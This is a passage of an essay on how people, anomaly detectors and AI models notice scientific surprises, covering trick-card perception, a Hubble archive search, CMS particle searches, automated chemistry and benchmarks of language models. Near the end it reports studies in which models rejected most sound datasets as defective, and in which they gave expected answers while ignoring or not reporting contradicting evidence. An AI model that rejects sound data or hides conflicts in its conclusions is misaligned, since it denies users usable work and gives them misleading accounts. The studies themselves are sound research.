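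Medicine has a partial remedy. A radiologist who examines a scan for pneumonia may find a lung nodule, known as an incidental finding. According to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, radiologists seldom make such findings by chance. They are trained to look for problems other than the one they were asked about, and they may have specific search strategies for this. Like the routine questions about side effects in drug trials, this training gives the expert a second task, which helps with the kinds of surprise that someone has thought to include.

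### Red spades and black hearts

An expectation can also change what people think they saw. In *On the Perception of Incongruity*, Bruner and Postman (1949) showed playing cards to 28 students for times that increased from a hundredth of a second to a full second. Some were trick cards with the colours reversed, such as a black three of hearts or a red six of spades. After each exposure, the students reported what they had seen.

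On average, the students needed 28 milliseconds to recognize a normal card and 114 to recognize a trick card. By 350 milliseconds they had recognized every normal card, but after a second they still hadn't recognized about a tenth of the trick cards. Of the 28 students, 27 saw a trick card as a normal one at least once. They would confidently call a red six of spades either the six of hearts or an ordinary black six of spades. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row.

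Others saw a compromise between the card and what they expected. Half the students reported odd colours for the red trick cards, including purple, brown and black in red light. More than half became confused at some point, and one was no longer sure what a spade looked like. Some felt that something was wrong before they could say what. Six complained, correctly, that the symbols were upside down for the suit they thought they were seeing, and four of them later identified the card.

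The students improved once they knew that trick cards existed. They needed 360 milliseconds to recognize a trick card when it was the first card they saw, 230 when they had already seen one trick card, and 84 after two or three. Practice with normal cards did not help. These figures imply an overall average higher than 114 milliseconds, so the direction of the trend is more trustworthy than its exact size. The trend suggests that one confirmed surprise makes people more ready to see the next, as long as it is of the same kind.

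Kuhn used the experiment as a model of how scientists respond to anomalies, but the finding is less secure than its fame suggests. A catalogue of replications, FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, lists only one attempt to repeat it, by Horner and Tung in 2011, with a mixed outcome. They concluded that their results did not fit Bruner and Postman's idea that people resist seeing the incongruous.

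The experiment also shows a danger in relying on people's descriptions. When a student mistakes an anomalous card for an ordinary six of hearts, the report looks like any other observation, so nothing in the record prompts anyone to investigate. If a technician likewise writes down an anomalous result as a normal one, a detector that reads only the notes cannot recover it, though one connected directly to the instrument might.

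### Seeing more than one reports

Most experiments on inattentional blindness ask people whether they noticed anything unusual, and some who answer "no" may have seen more than they report. *Did you perceive the invisible gorilla after all?* (Young, 2024) describes five experiments in which Makaela Nartker of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues tested this with about 25,000 participants. In the first, participants judged which line of a briefly displayed cross was longer. A red line then appeared unexpectedly at one side of the screen. Just over a quarter said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers told them a line had appeared and asked which side it was on, and 64% answered correctly.

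Guessing would give 50%. The result could mean that about 28% of these people knew the answer and the rest guessed, or that all of them had a faint impression that was often wrong. In a more demanding experiment, an extra shape crossed the screen for five seconds while participants counted how often moving squares bounced off the edges. The 57% who said they had noticed nothing still did better than chance, as a group, at naming the shape and its colour.

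Nartker and colleagues also found that people are cautious about saying they noticed something. To measure this, they included trials with no extra object and used signal detection theory, which separates how well people detect an object from how willing they are to report it. The Transmitter quotes Samuel Robson, a psychologist who was not involved in the study, calling this an important step because a tendency to favour one answer can distort the percentage of correct answers.

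These results matter for theories of consciousness, since many researchers had taken inattentional blindness to show that people are aware only of what they attend to. They matter less for discovery. The experimenters could ask whether the line was on the left or the right because they had put it there. A colleague in a laboratory, who doesn't know what the anomaly is, can ask only something like "Did anything look odd?", and these participants answered "no" to that question. Still, the findings suggest that a more specific prompt, such as a picture of the region where something unusual happened, might bring out an observation that a general question would not.

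### A second observer without the task

The people in these experiments knew enough to recognize what they missed. General understanding may therefore not be enough for a system to notice surprises, because a general model given a task might also attend only to what the task requires. Researchers have since tested this by giving the gorilla dataset to language models.

This is also a problem for defenders of narrow tools if they rely on the specialist to notice the unexpected. A microbiologist who would think of antibiotics when shown a dead culture might scroll past the same culture while checking yields. The defenders' proposal is stronger when the program detects the anomaly. A detector that compares each lung image with ordinary ones isn't searching for nodules. It might flag a large dark shape without identifying it, and the radiologists all recognized the gorilla once somebody pointed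 it out. A narrow predictor trained only to find nodules wouldn't help, because it would have the same task as the radiologist.

False alarms would limit the benefit. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of images, the last patient's 239 images would produce two or three false flags alongside the gorilla, and a radiologist could check them quickly. The other four patients' scans, about 1,000 images in total, would produce about ten more false flags and contain no gorilla. Hughes reports that radiologists go through a patient's scan in under three minutes, so even these few interruptions would noticeably slow the work. After enough false alarms, a radiologist might start dismissing the flags as automatically as Bruner and Postman's students dismissed the colour of a card.

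## Anomaly detectors in use: what they find and what people still do

Astronomers, particle physicists and chemists already use programs to detect anomalies, while specialists still do most of the other steps, so results from these fields are a fair test of the case for narrow tools.

### A hundred million Hubble images

*AnomalyMatch* (Gómez, Ruhberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a European Space Agency program of the same name that finds rare objects in large collections of images. A user supplies a few images labelled as anomalies, some labelled as ordinary, and many more without labels. The program starts with a neural network that has already learned general visual features from everyday photographs, and trains it further on the labelled and unlabelled images together.

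Training penalizes the network for wrong answers on labelled images. For an unlabelled image, the program has to create a label. It flips or crops the image slightly, and if the network is very confident in its answer (95%, for example), the program uses that answer as the label. It then distorts the same image heavily, by rotating it or changing its contrast, and penalizes the network if the answer changes. This semi-supervised learning lets the network learn from thousands of images that nobody has looked at. The program next ranks the unlabelled images by anomaly score. An expert checks the top of the list, confirms the real anomalies, corrects the mistakes, and trains the network again.

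O'Ryan and Gómez (2025), in *Identifying astrophysical anomalies in 99.6 million source cutouts*, applied the program to small images cut from the Hubble Space Telescope archive. They wanted more examples of protoplanetary discs, the dusty discs around young stars, seen from the side, where they look like butterflies or hamburgers. They began with three examples and 128 ordinary images. The network also gave high scores to other odd-looking objects, such as merging galaxies, and the astronomers decided to look for those too. By the end they had labelled 1,400 images, 375 of them as anomalies.

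The trained network then scored the whole archive in two and a half days. The astronomers took the 5,000 images with the highest scores, but many were duplicates because the underlying catalogue had split large galaxies into several entries. Removing the duplicates left 1,339 separate objects. O'Ryan classified them by eye, checked them against the literature, and judged 163 to be ordinary galaxies, star fields or image faults, which left 1,176 anomalies. ESA's *1400 quirky objects found in Hubble's archive* (2026) gives a figure of more than 1,300, which is close to the total before he removed those 163.

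Over 80% of the anomalies belonged to rare classes that astronomers already knew. There were 629 mergers, 140 candidate gravitational lenses, in which the gravity of a nearer galaxy bends the light of a more distant one into an arc or ring, and 35 jellyfish galaxies, which trail gas as they move through a cluster. The literature had no record of 417 of the mergers, 86 of the candidate lenses and 18 of the jellyfish galaxies. The paper's total of 811 undocumented objects includes ordinary ones, and its table of classes implies about 750 undocumented anomalies. O'Ryan put 164 irregular galaxies in a general "odd" class and could not classify another 43 objects.

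### What the examples taught the program

AnomalyMatch measures how much an image resembles things that a user has marked as odd, rather than how unusual the image is. A dense star field may be a strong outlier among pictures of galaxies, but the astronomers had labelled star fields as ordinary, so the network learned to give them low scores. This labelling helps separate significant anomalies from mere outliers, because people supply some of the judgment before the search begins.

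However, the program can miss kinds of oddity that are not among its examples. Gómez and colleagues tested it on galaxies that volunteers had voted on, counting a galaxy as anomalous if at least 90% of its votes were for "odd". When the program started with six anomalies and 394 ordinary galaxies, only 24% of the images in the top 0.1% of its ranking were anomalies, and 12% in the top 1%. With more examples, it still gave low scores to ring galaxies, probably because the training images had not included any.

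The program used in the Hubble search can go somewhat beyond its examples. It found a lensed quasar, a very bright galactic core whose light a nearer galaxy has split into several points, before anyone had shown it one. But lensed quasars look something like lenses and mergers, and all five that the search found were already known. O'Ryan and Gómez acknowledge that the program would probably miss an anomaly with a fundamentally different shape from its examples. The classifier that recognized bottles after seeing cups, but did badly on hamsters, had the same weakness.

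The 43 unclassified objects are the most likely to include something new, but so far they have only been flagged as anomalies. O'Ryan and Gómez note that some may not be galaxies but "other objects that we have limited expertise in classifying". They published the images because specialists in other fields might be able to classify them.

The search also changed direction because the astronomers were open to other finds. If they had cared only about protoplanetary discs, they would have marked the mergers as mistakes and trained the network to ignore them. Something like this happened with images from Euclid, a European space telescope that is surveying about a third of the sky. Teams searching its first data for gravitational lenses treated ring galaxies mainly as false positives, since a ring of stars can look like a ring of bent light. In *Comparing Active Anomaly Detection Frameworks*,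 Sreejith and Nichol (2026) searched the same release without a fixed target and collected 202 ring galaxies. They know of no dedicated catalogue of ring galaxies from those data. This is a real but milder version of the automated laboratory that throws away an antibiotic, since the images were still in the archive when someone with a different interest searched them.

People did much of the work in that search. Sreejith inspected 10,000 images that two programs had selected and found 799 unusual ones. She devised the eight categories as she went. She and Nichol then rechecked the finds and moved several objects between the lens and ring classes. That left 202 peculiar galaxies that fitted none of the other categories.

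The choice of program also mattered. Sreejith and Nichol compared three programs that learn from a user's feedback by counting the interesting objects among each one's first 100 suggestions.

| Program | Variable stars, from brightness records | Merging or disturbed galaxies, from Euclid images |
|---|---|---|
| Protege | 83 | 19 |
| PineForest | 78 | 70 |
| Astronomaly | 38 | 29 |

The best of the three detectors on one kind of data was the worst on the other, even though all three received the same description of each object. So if a team uses only one detector and it flags nothing, that isn't good evidence that the data contain nothing odd.

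### Searching for new particles without a theory

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, smash protons together to search for new particles. Most of their searches test a particular theory by looking for what it predicts. A model-agnostic search looks instead for any departure from known physics. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) describes the first such search with machine learning at CMS, one of the collider's large detectors.

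The search assumes only that a heavy unknown particle decays into two lighter ones, each of which produces a narrow spray of particles called a jet. Such jets should have an unusual internal structure, such as several dense cores. Five programs each give every collision an anomaly score. Physicists keep the most anomalous 1% and plot the combined mass of the two jets. Ordinary collisions form a smooth, falling curve, and a new particle would add a bump at its mass.

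The five programs use different definitions of "anomalous". One learns to compress and rebuild ordinary jets, so it rebuilds strange ones badly, and its error is used as the anomaly score. Three others learn to tell real collisions in one mass range from a sample that should be almost entirely ordinary. They can learn only from differences between the two sets, so if one set contains a new particle, they can learn to recognize it without anyone having described it. The fifth uses simulated particles as a loose guide to what an anomaly might look like.

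Collisions at very high mass are rare, so the first program would have flagged them for their rarity alone, which would have distorted the curve. To prevent this, the physicists made the program's threshold depend on mass.

To test whether the method could find something real, the team applied it to an unlabelled sample of jets that contained top quarks, which physicists discovered in 1995. The program clearly isolated the top-quark jets. The physicists then checked which measurements had most influenced the score, and found that the selected jets had a mass of about 173 gigaelectronvolts, contained a bottom quark and had three cores, which are the properties of a top quark. So physicists can use a detector to learn what is strange about its candidates as well as how strange they are. This description was easy to recognize, however, because every particle physicist knows the top quark.

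The main search found no new particle. Physicists express an excess in standard deviations, or sigma, and the largest was 2.9 sigma. If there is no new particle, chance produces an excess at least that large at a given mass with probability p = 0.0019, or about once in 530 tries. That sounds impressive, but the search looked at many masses, so the look-elsewhere effect applies. If it amounted to N independent places to look, the probability of at least one such excess somewhere would be

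1 − (1 − p)^N.

The chance of at least one such false alarm is about 9% with 50 places and about 31% with 200. (Both numbers of places are invented for illustration.) The usual standard for a discovery is 5 sigma, which corresponds to a chance of about one in 3.5 million at a single place. Even with 200 places, the chance of a false alarm that large is about one in 17,000.

Running five programs on the same collisions raises the chance of a false alarm, though by less than running five separate experiments would. Because the programs share data, agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. Two of them had their largest excess at the same mass, but one is a variant of the other.

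The correction for looking in many places accounts only for chance. Suppose physicists expect 10,000 ordinary collisions in some range and see 10,300. Random variation is about the square root of 10,000, or 100, so the excess is 3 sigma. If their estimate of the ordinary collisions could also be wrong by 2%, or 200, the combined uncertainty is √(100² + 200²), about 224, and the excess shrinks to 1.3 sigma. With a hundred times as much data, the excess would be 30 sigma counting random variation alone, but only 1.5 sigma counting both uncertainties, because a systematic error like the 2% one does not average out. Grosso and colleagues warn that a classifier may pick up a slow drift in the detector's calibration instead of new physics, and that errors in simulations can lead to false discoveries. People who know the equipment have to rule out such errors, as Penzias and Wilson did.

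The tools have not yet led to a discovery in particle physics, but there may have been nothing to find, so this is little evidence about whether they would recognize one. It does mean that the last two steps remain untested in that field. Smaller excesses do accumulate, and someone has to decide which ones deserve years of further work. *On the Statistical Interpretation of Discoveries in LHC Data* (2026) cites a working group's list of them.

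### Mixing chemicals at random

In 2011 the chemists Andrew McNally, Christopher Prier and David MacMillan, at Princeton University, published a method for making chance discoveries more often, which they called "accelerated serendipity". If a random mixture of chemicals rarely does anything new and useful, the simplest remedy is to test far more mixtures. If one mixture in 2,000 gives a useful new reaction, a chemist who tries five a day would need 400 days on average to find one, but an automated system that tries 500 a day would need four.

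The Princeton group used automated equipment to run many combinations of molecules that were not known to react with each other, and checked for unexpected products. Under light and with a suitable catalyst, one combination joined an amine to a ring-shaped molecule at the carbon atom next to the amine's nitrogen. The product was a benzylic amine, a structure common in medicines. In Yaqub's scheme this is Bushian serendipity, since the chemists had no particular problem in mind but their find solved an existing one. The chemists knew from their own field that drug makers wanted such molecules, information the equipment did not have.

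Lee Cronin's group at the University of Glasgow automated more of the noticing. In a 2018 paper, Jarosław Granda, Cronin and colleagues described a robot that mixed chemicals, measured the result with spectrometers, and used machine learning to decide whether a reaction had occurred. After trying just over 10% of about 1,000 possible combinations, the system could predict the reactivity of the rest with more than 80% accuracy. A chemist followed up the predictions by hand and discovered four reactions.

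The group's 2021 robotic system looked for reactivity without needing to know which chemicals were in the flask. It ran 1,018 reactions from 15 starting materials. Some products were well known and others predictable, but one common reagent joined with copies of itself in a way the researchers considered impossible to predict. The system kept that result because it was designed to look for reactivity of any kind, which is close to rewarding surprise. A program designed to find a chosen product would have had no basis for keeping it. But the system had no measure of whether a new reaction was useful.

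A more recent approach searches old data for results that chemists overlooked. In 2025 Valentine Ananikov's group in Moscow published a search engine for stored mass spectra, which record the masses of the molecules in a sample. Chemists usually check a spectrum for the product they wanted and ignore the other peaks. The search engine takes a list of products that might have formed, works out the pattern each would leave, and looks for it in years of stored spectra. It found reactions that nobody had described, including one in experiments on a very well-studied reaction. The method can find only what the instrument recorded, and a person or program must still propose the products to search for.

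### How the work was divided

| Step | Hubble search | CMS search | Reactivity-seeking robot (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The network ranked images, using examples that people had labelled | Programs scored collisions, and a statistical fit looked for bumps | A classifier compared spectra and flagged mixtures that had reacted |
| Ruling out error | Software removed duplicates, and O'Ryan checked each object | Software ran tests that physicists had designed | A chemist followed up promising mixtures by hand |
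| Judging significance | The astronomers chose which kinds of object mattered | No excess was large enough to need interpreting | Chemists judged which reactions were new and worth having |
| Pursuing | The astronomers published a catalogue for others to study | Physicists are extending the search to other kinds of collision | Chemists investigated the new reactions |

In each field, software detected most of the anomalies, people and software both checked them, and people judged their significance. Defenders of narrow tools recommend this division of work, and it has produced real discoveries. But nearly all of those discoveries were useful or interesting within the field where researchers were searching. None of these cases tests whether a specialist would recognize an anomaly whose value lay in a distant field.

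The advantage in scale is clearest in the Hubble archive. Astronomers requested each image to observe a particular target, so many of the undocumented objects were probably in the background of images that experts had already studied. Like the radiologists who missed the gorilla, those experts were looking for something else. A detector also scores the last image by the same standard as the first.

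The anomaly detectors in the CMS search also depended less on a correct guess about which particle to look for. Physicists compared the five anomaly detectors with a conventional filter for jets with two cores. The filter helped find simulated particles that produced such jets, but it was much worse than no filter for particles that produced three-core jets. The anomaly detectors did better than no filter in both cases, though a search designed for the right particle was still more sensitive.

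The weaknesses begin with the data the anomaly detectors receive. The Hubble images were small greyscale squares in one colour band, and O'Ryan and Gómez had not processed them to bring out very faint features, which could have hidden the tails of some jellyfish galaxies. At the Large Hadron Collider, protons cross paths 40 million times a second, and electronics must decide within a few microseconds which collisions to keep, with the rest lost permanently. CMS now runs two anomaly detectors at this stage to help choose what to record, and in 2024 they selected more than four billion collisions for storage. According to Vami, the next step is to search this collection for signals that the usual selection would have discarded.

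False alarms are a harder problem, because significant anomalies are rare. Suppose one image in 100,000 contains one, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of ordinary images. Among 100 million images, it would find 900 of the 1,000 significant anomalies and raise about 100,000 false alarms. Fewer than 1% of the flagged images would contain a significant anomaly. The Hubble search had a far better rate, with only 12% of its final list judged ordinary, but it counted any rare galaxy as a success and covered only the top 5,000 scores. Nobody knows how many anomalies had lower scores.

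### When experts run out of time

*Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B* (Holloway, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest Euclid search for gravitational lenses, which used the telescope's first full data release. The target was known, so the programs were narrow predictors, but people had to review the output as they would review a list of anomalies. Neural networks scored 68 million objects. Volunteers looked at about 300,000 of them, and researchers who study lenses graded about 30,000. The search found 15,072 definite or probable lenses.

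In the volunteers' stage, non-experts can do some of the work of ruling out error. The system tests each volunteer on images with known answers and weights their votes by their results. Someone who has recognized 9 out of 10 test lenses gets an estimated success rate of (1 + 9)/(2 + 10), or 83%. If the same person has called 1 of 18 ordinary galaxies a lens, the estimated error rate is (1 + 1)/(2 + 18), or 10%. A "lens" vote from this volunteer multiplies the odds that the object is a lens by 0.83/0.10, or about 8.3. Every object starts with a 0.05% probability of being a lens, and five such votes in a row would raise it to about 95%.

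Expert time was still the main limit. The experts could grade only a few tens of thousands of objects, so the team had to set a high threshold for sending them candidates. The team estimates that the main search found 73% of the definite lenses but only 34% of the definite and probable ones combined. Thousands were lost at the last stage before expert grading. Holloway and colleagues expect the missing lenses to include a higher share of ambiguous or unusual systems, so the shortage of expert time would make serendipitous discoveries less likely.

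Some experts were also much more willing than others to call an object a definite lens, perhaps because they differed in experience, fatigue or what they took "probable" to mean. Each object therefore received several grades, typically ten. The team expects the full Euclid survey and others like it to produce more than 200,000 candidates that need inspection, which at ten grades each would take more than two million judgments.

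The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which began a ten-year survey on 30 June 2026, will issue up to seven million alerts a night about things that have moved or changed brightness, according to Space Daily's *A camera the size of a small car* (2026). At ten seconds each, a person would need more than 19,000 hours to read one night's alerts. If a detector passed on one alert in 10,000, a person could glance at the remaining 700 in about two hours, but checking each one for ten minutes would take nearly 120 hours. A smaller stream is still manageable. *Anomaly Hunter for Alerts (AHA)* (2026) describes a detector on the Zwicky survey's live alerts that produced 87 candidates of one rank in 25 days, or three to four a day.

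Better programs will reduce some of the work people do. For the clearest Euclid lenses, the networks alone were already right about 74% of the time, and the new catalogue will provide more examples for training. Software that tries to reconstruct how the light was bent can also test whether a candidate is a lens. For exploding stars and other short-lived events, *The automation of optical transient discovery and classification in Rubin-era time-domain astronomy* (2025) reports that a system has already discovered and classified one entirely without human help.

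These improvements work best for known kinds of object, because the programs need examples to learn from or a theory to test against. They could free experts to study the objects that fit no class, of which there may not be many. The Hubble search found 43 in nearly 100 million images. One person could look through 43 pictures in an hour, but O'Ryan could not say what these objects were after looking at them. Identifying them requires more knowledge and further observations. General AI systems such as SciLink and AutoDiscovery are attempts to automate some of the judgment that these searches leave to people.

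## Controlled tests of AI models: do they notice and act on surprises?

Most tests that plant a surprise for an AI model use general language models. But one argument against narrow predictors is that they lack a world model, and researchers have also tested that claim, using planets as the test case.

### Predicting orbits without Newton

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. The network learned to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier positions, given at regular intervals. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error.

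Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits accurately, by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned this law by training it a little more to predict the force on each planet, using 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples. A network that already represented masses and distances should have needed only a few examples, but this network predicted the forces poorly.

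They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search recovered the correct law from a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

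A test with the board game Othello suggests that such networks instead learn mainly what helps them predict the next move. Networks trained on records of games chose a legal move about 90% of the time or more. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, its version often had pieces in the wrong places but still allowed the same legal moves as the real board. Two different boards can allow the same moves, so distinguishing them would do little to improve a network's predictions.

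A network as accurate as the orbit predictor could be very good at noticing anomalies, such as a planet straying slightly from its predicted path, as Mercury did. But explaining the deviation by an unseen planet, as Le Verrier did for Uranus, requires working back from the motion to a force and from the force to a mass. The network has no consistent law to do this with, so an astronomer would have to do it.

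However, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced this failure to the network's design rather than to narrow training itself. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network a separate symbol for each, so it had to learn from the data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. It learned only roughly how the bins were arranged. Liu and colleagues used the actual coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Their network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When they also limited it to the last few positions, too few to reveal a whole ellipse, it developed an internal representation of Newtonian forces.

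Their version of the problem was easier, with one planet orbiting a fixed sun whose mass never changed. They also knew that in Newton's mechanics the next position depends only on the most recent ones. Someone studying an unknown system would have to guess which restriction would help. And a network that had learned Newton's law would still have a world model only of gravity, which wouldn't help with recognizing that a protein might be useful in a hospital.

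### Seeing what the plot shows

General models have the broad knowledge that the orbit network lacked, but they don't always use it when they analyze data. *Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025), a blog post, describes an informal test of two 2024 models, ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the dataset in which most students without set hypotheses had noticed the gorilla. The blogger gave both models the open-ended instructions. Each plotted steps against BMI and reported averages and correlations, but neither mentioned anything strange about the shape of the plot.

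The models did better when the blogger uploaded a picture of the plot and asked about it. ChatGPT replied that the points formed an "artistic pattern". Claude described curves and bands that real measurements would not form, and concluded that someone had probably generated or heavily processed the data. Neither named the gorilla, but Claude reached the important conclusion that nobody should trust the averages. The blogger had only one conversation with each model, so the test is mainly of historical interest.

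Simon Couch and Sara Altman, who work on data-analysis software at Posit, built a more systematic test called bluffbench. In *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see* (2025), they secretly altered 11 well-known datasets and asked models to plot and describe them. In a famous table of cars, for example, they reversed the horsepower figures, so that the plot showed more powerful cars going further on a gallon of fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all described the usual pattern, in which more powerful cars use more fuel.

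The models could usually read a plot when they had no expectations about it. With neutral column names, they were right 67% to 85% of the time. With invented datasets whose names only suggested a relationship, such as study hours and exam scores, they were right 50% to 65% of the time. On the altered famous datasets, they scored about 10%. Their knowledge therefore made them worse at the task, much as Bruner and Postman's students mistook a red six of spades for the six of hearts.

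Couch and Altman tried several remedies, with little effect. They let the model write private notes, gave it more time to reason, and had a second model describe the plot. When they started the answer with the correct description, the model contradicted it. In another post, Altman and Couch (2026) report that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never noticed that larger diamonds had become cheaper in an altered table of prices.

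Newer models did what these remedies could not. *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* (Couch and Altman, 2026) lists each model that set a record on the altered famous datasets.

| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33% |
| Gemma 4 26B | March 2026 | 39% |
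| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 73% |

If the later tests kept the original design of 11 datasets and three attempts at each, Claude Fable 5 was right in 24 of 33 attempts and Gemini 2.5 Pro in only three. Nearly all of Fable's failures were on questions that a safety filter for biology had passed to an older model. Couch and Altman think any human data scientist would score close to 100%, but they did not test this. They also warn that newer models' training data may have included descriptions of bluffbench. However, models also mostly caught the new versions of the trick that they tried for a successor test.

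The successor, bluffbench2, which Posit published in July 2026, uses subtler oddities. They are based on faults that occur in real data, such as a stuck sensor, a column with mixed units, or patients' missing cholesterol values filled in with points exactly on a straight line. The model first does a few routine tasks, as it would in an ordinary session, and then makes a plot that contains the oddity. It earns a full point for mentioning the oddity without prompting and half a point for mentioning it only when the user asks what it sees in the plot.

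The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 16%. A model earned half a point for an oddity it mentioned only when asked, so this score could mean anything from 16% of the oddities mentioned, all without prompting, to 32%, all only when asked. Each model left at least 68% unmentioned, even after a direct question.

This supports Posit's view that the main limit is vision. A model that had seen the oddity but thought it unimportant would probably mention it when asked. Models also reported the oddities consistently when the designers made them slightly more obvious. But the models' behaviour matters too. They sometimes added a fitted line to a plot without being asked, and were then much less likely to notice the oddity. The line may have hidden it, or drawn the model's attention to the trend. Posit did not assign the lines at random, so it is also possible that models tend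 to add them to plots whose oddities are harder to see.

Posit did not measure a human baseline for bluffbench2 either. It expects an attentive data analyst to do very well, but the radiologists who missed a gorilla in a lung scan were also attentive experts. A fair comparison would give analysts the same routine tasks and plots without telling them that anything was wrong.

If vision is what limits the models, that limit may not last long. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page reports that Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6% on a test of reading professional charts, GPT-6 Astra 71%, and Claude Fable 5.1 46.2%. Answering the test's specific questions about a chart is easier than noticing a fault that nobody has mentioned. But a model doesn't have to rely on vision. A few lines of code would find a sensor that repeats one value or points that lie exactly on a line. A simple anomaly detector might also find them,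 if someone thought to run it.

### Doubting a result

A false result may look ordinary, in which case better vision will not help. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) turned 30 neuroscience papers into simulated research projects. At each stage the model proposed a topic, designed a study and received a result. It then chose whether to repeat the study, move to another topic or draw a conclusion. Sometimes the simulation returned a plausible result that contradicted the original paper. The models, all from 2025, included GPT-5, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

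When Cui showed the models the false results on their own and asked whether each was scientifically valid, many were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. When false results came up during a project, the models in some settings chose to repeat the study even less often than that. Cui concludes that long projects weaken critical judgment because the model concentrates on keeping a coherent story and moving forward.

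The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the two figures measure different things. A model that doubted a result during a project but moved on anyway would count as having missed it. The models also almost never repeated a study whose result was true, and a hit rate below 50% need not mean that a model judges worse than chance. In an invented example, one model calls half of all results false, whether they are or not, and another repeats 40% of the studies with false results and 2% of those with true ones. The second model has the lower hit rate, but its decision to repeat a study multiplies the odds that the result is false by 20, while the first model's verdict doesn't change those odds.

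It is also unclear how many of the false results anyone could have spotted, since neuroscience experiments often come out either way. Cui cites a 2025 paper reporting that language models predict neuroscience results better than human experts. The sensible response to a plausible but wrong result may be to repeat the study routinely, like the automated laboratory's rule for dead cultures, instead of relying on anyone's judgment of the text.

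More recent models can err in the opposite direction, by failing to accept sound data. In *DISCERN*, Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026) gave eight models real life-science datasets, some sound and some with planted defects. The defects included contamination with stray genetic material and the use of two incompatible versions of the human genome. Each model checked eight sound datasets, and together the models accepted the data in only 19 of the 64 checks. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score, accepted one of its eight, and Claude Opus 5 accepted five.

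The models in *DISCERN* had to vet data, which probably explains much of the difference. People who watched for anything unusual in a series of scatterplots also reported gorillas that were not there. In a laboratory, such caution would lead to repeated experiments and discarded data. If a model rejects most sound datasets, its user has little reason to look more closely at the few that contain something new.

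Rejecting data is particularly risky when the goal is discovery. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says that an outlier may be an error or "the first observation of a new phenomenon", and recommends that an AI system give a scientific reason before deleting one. It also proposes a permanent register of unexplained observations, with a note of which theory each one challenges. Ohm's extra noise at Bell Laboratories would have belonged in such a register.

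### Changing the answer

A model can notice a problem without fully accounting for it in its conclusion. In the parts of *DISCERN* that tested data analysis, models earned full marks for recognizing a problem in 425 cases. In 126 of these (30%), they earned only half marks for the conclusion because it did not fully reflect the problem. For example, a model might point out that a method is unsuited to the data and then report the method's result too confidently.

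Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, looked for this kind of lapse in more than 25,000 runs. The tasks ranged from setting up molecular simulations to identifying the ions in a solution with a limited number of chemical tests. The researchers used another model to label what each step of a run did, for example forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence or updating a belief, and to mark which steps depended on others.

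In 68% of the runs, the model gathered a piece of evidence but did not use it. It never updated a belief in 71% of the runs, and refuting evidence led it to revise a hypothesis in only 26%. Giving the models the first steps of a successful run helped with routine tasks. On tasks that required testing hypotheses, it helped only when the researchers supplied almost the whole solution.

The percentages may make the models look worse than they are, because they count runs rather than individual decisions. If a model ignores 5% of the results it gathers, a run with 22 results has a 68% chance of including at least one it ignored. A model that never meets contrary evidence also has no reason to revise its hypothesis. To compare these models with Dunbar's biologists, we would need to know what share of surprises led the models to revise a hypothesis. The study also used older models (GPT-4o, Claude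 Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling.

A more direct method is to change the evidence and see whether a model's answer changes. Zhang and Li (2026) did this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* with 18 questions about single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in thousands of individual cells. For each question, they made one version of the data without the crucial evidence and another in which the evidence pointed to a different answer. They confirmed each change with a statistic chosen in advance. The models tested included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

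On the original data, the three Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly. They also answered 83% correctly with no data, so most of the answers could have come from memory or from ruling out the other options. In one run, the model had to choose the gene that identifies the cells lining blood vessels, but the researchers had deleted that gene, PECAM1, from the data. The model noted that PECAM1 was missing and chose it anyway as "the only option left".

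When the evidence was missing, the Claude models said in 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the expected answer. The test format partly explains this, because the models had to choose from a list. When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, the models gave the unsupported answer less than half as often, and their accuracy on the original data did not fall.

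This excuse is weaker for reversed evidence, because the new answer was on the list. The Claude models chose the new answer in 61% of runs and kept the original in 30%. Keeping the original answer can be reasonable. If one dataset in 100 has swapped labels and a textbook fact of this kind is wrong one time in 10,000, a conflict is about 100 times as likely to come from swapped labels as from an error in the textbook. But a careful scientist would still report the conflict, and in most of the runs where the models kept the original answer, they never mentioned one.

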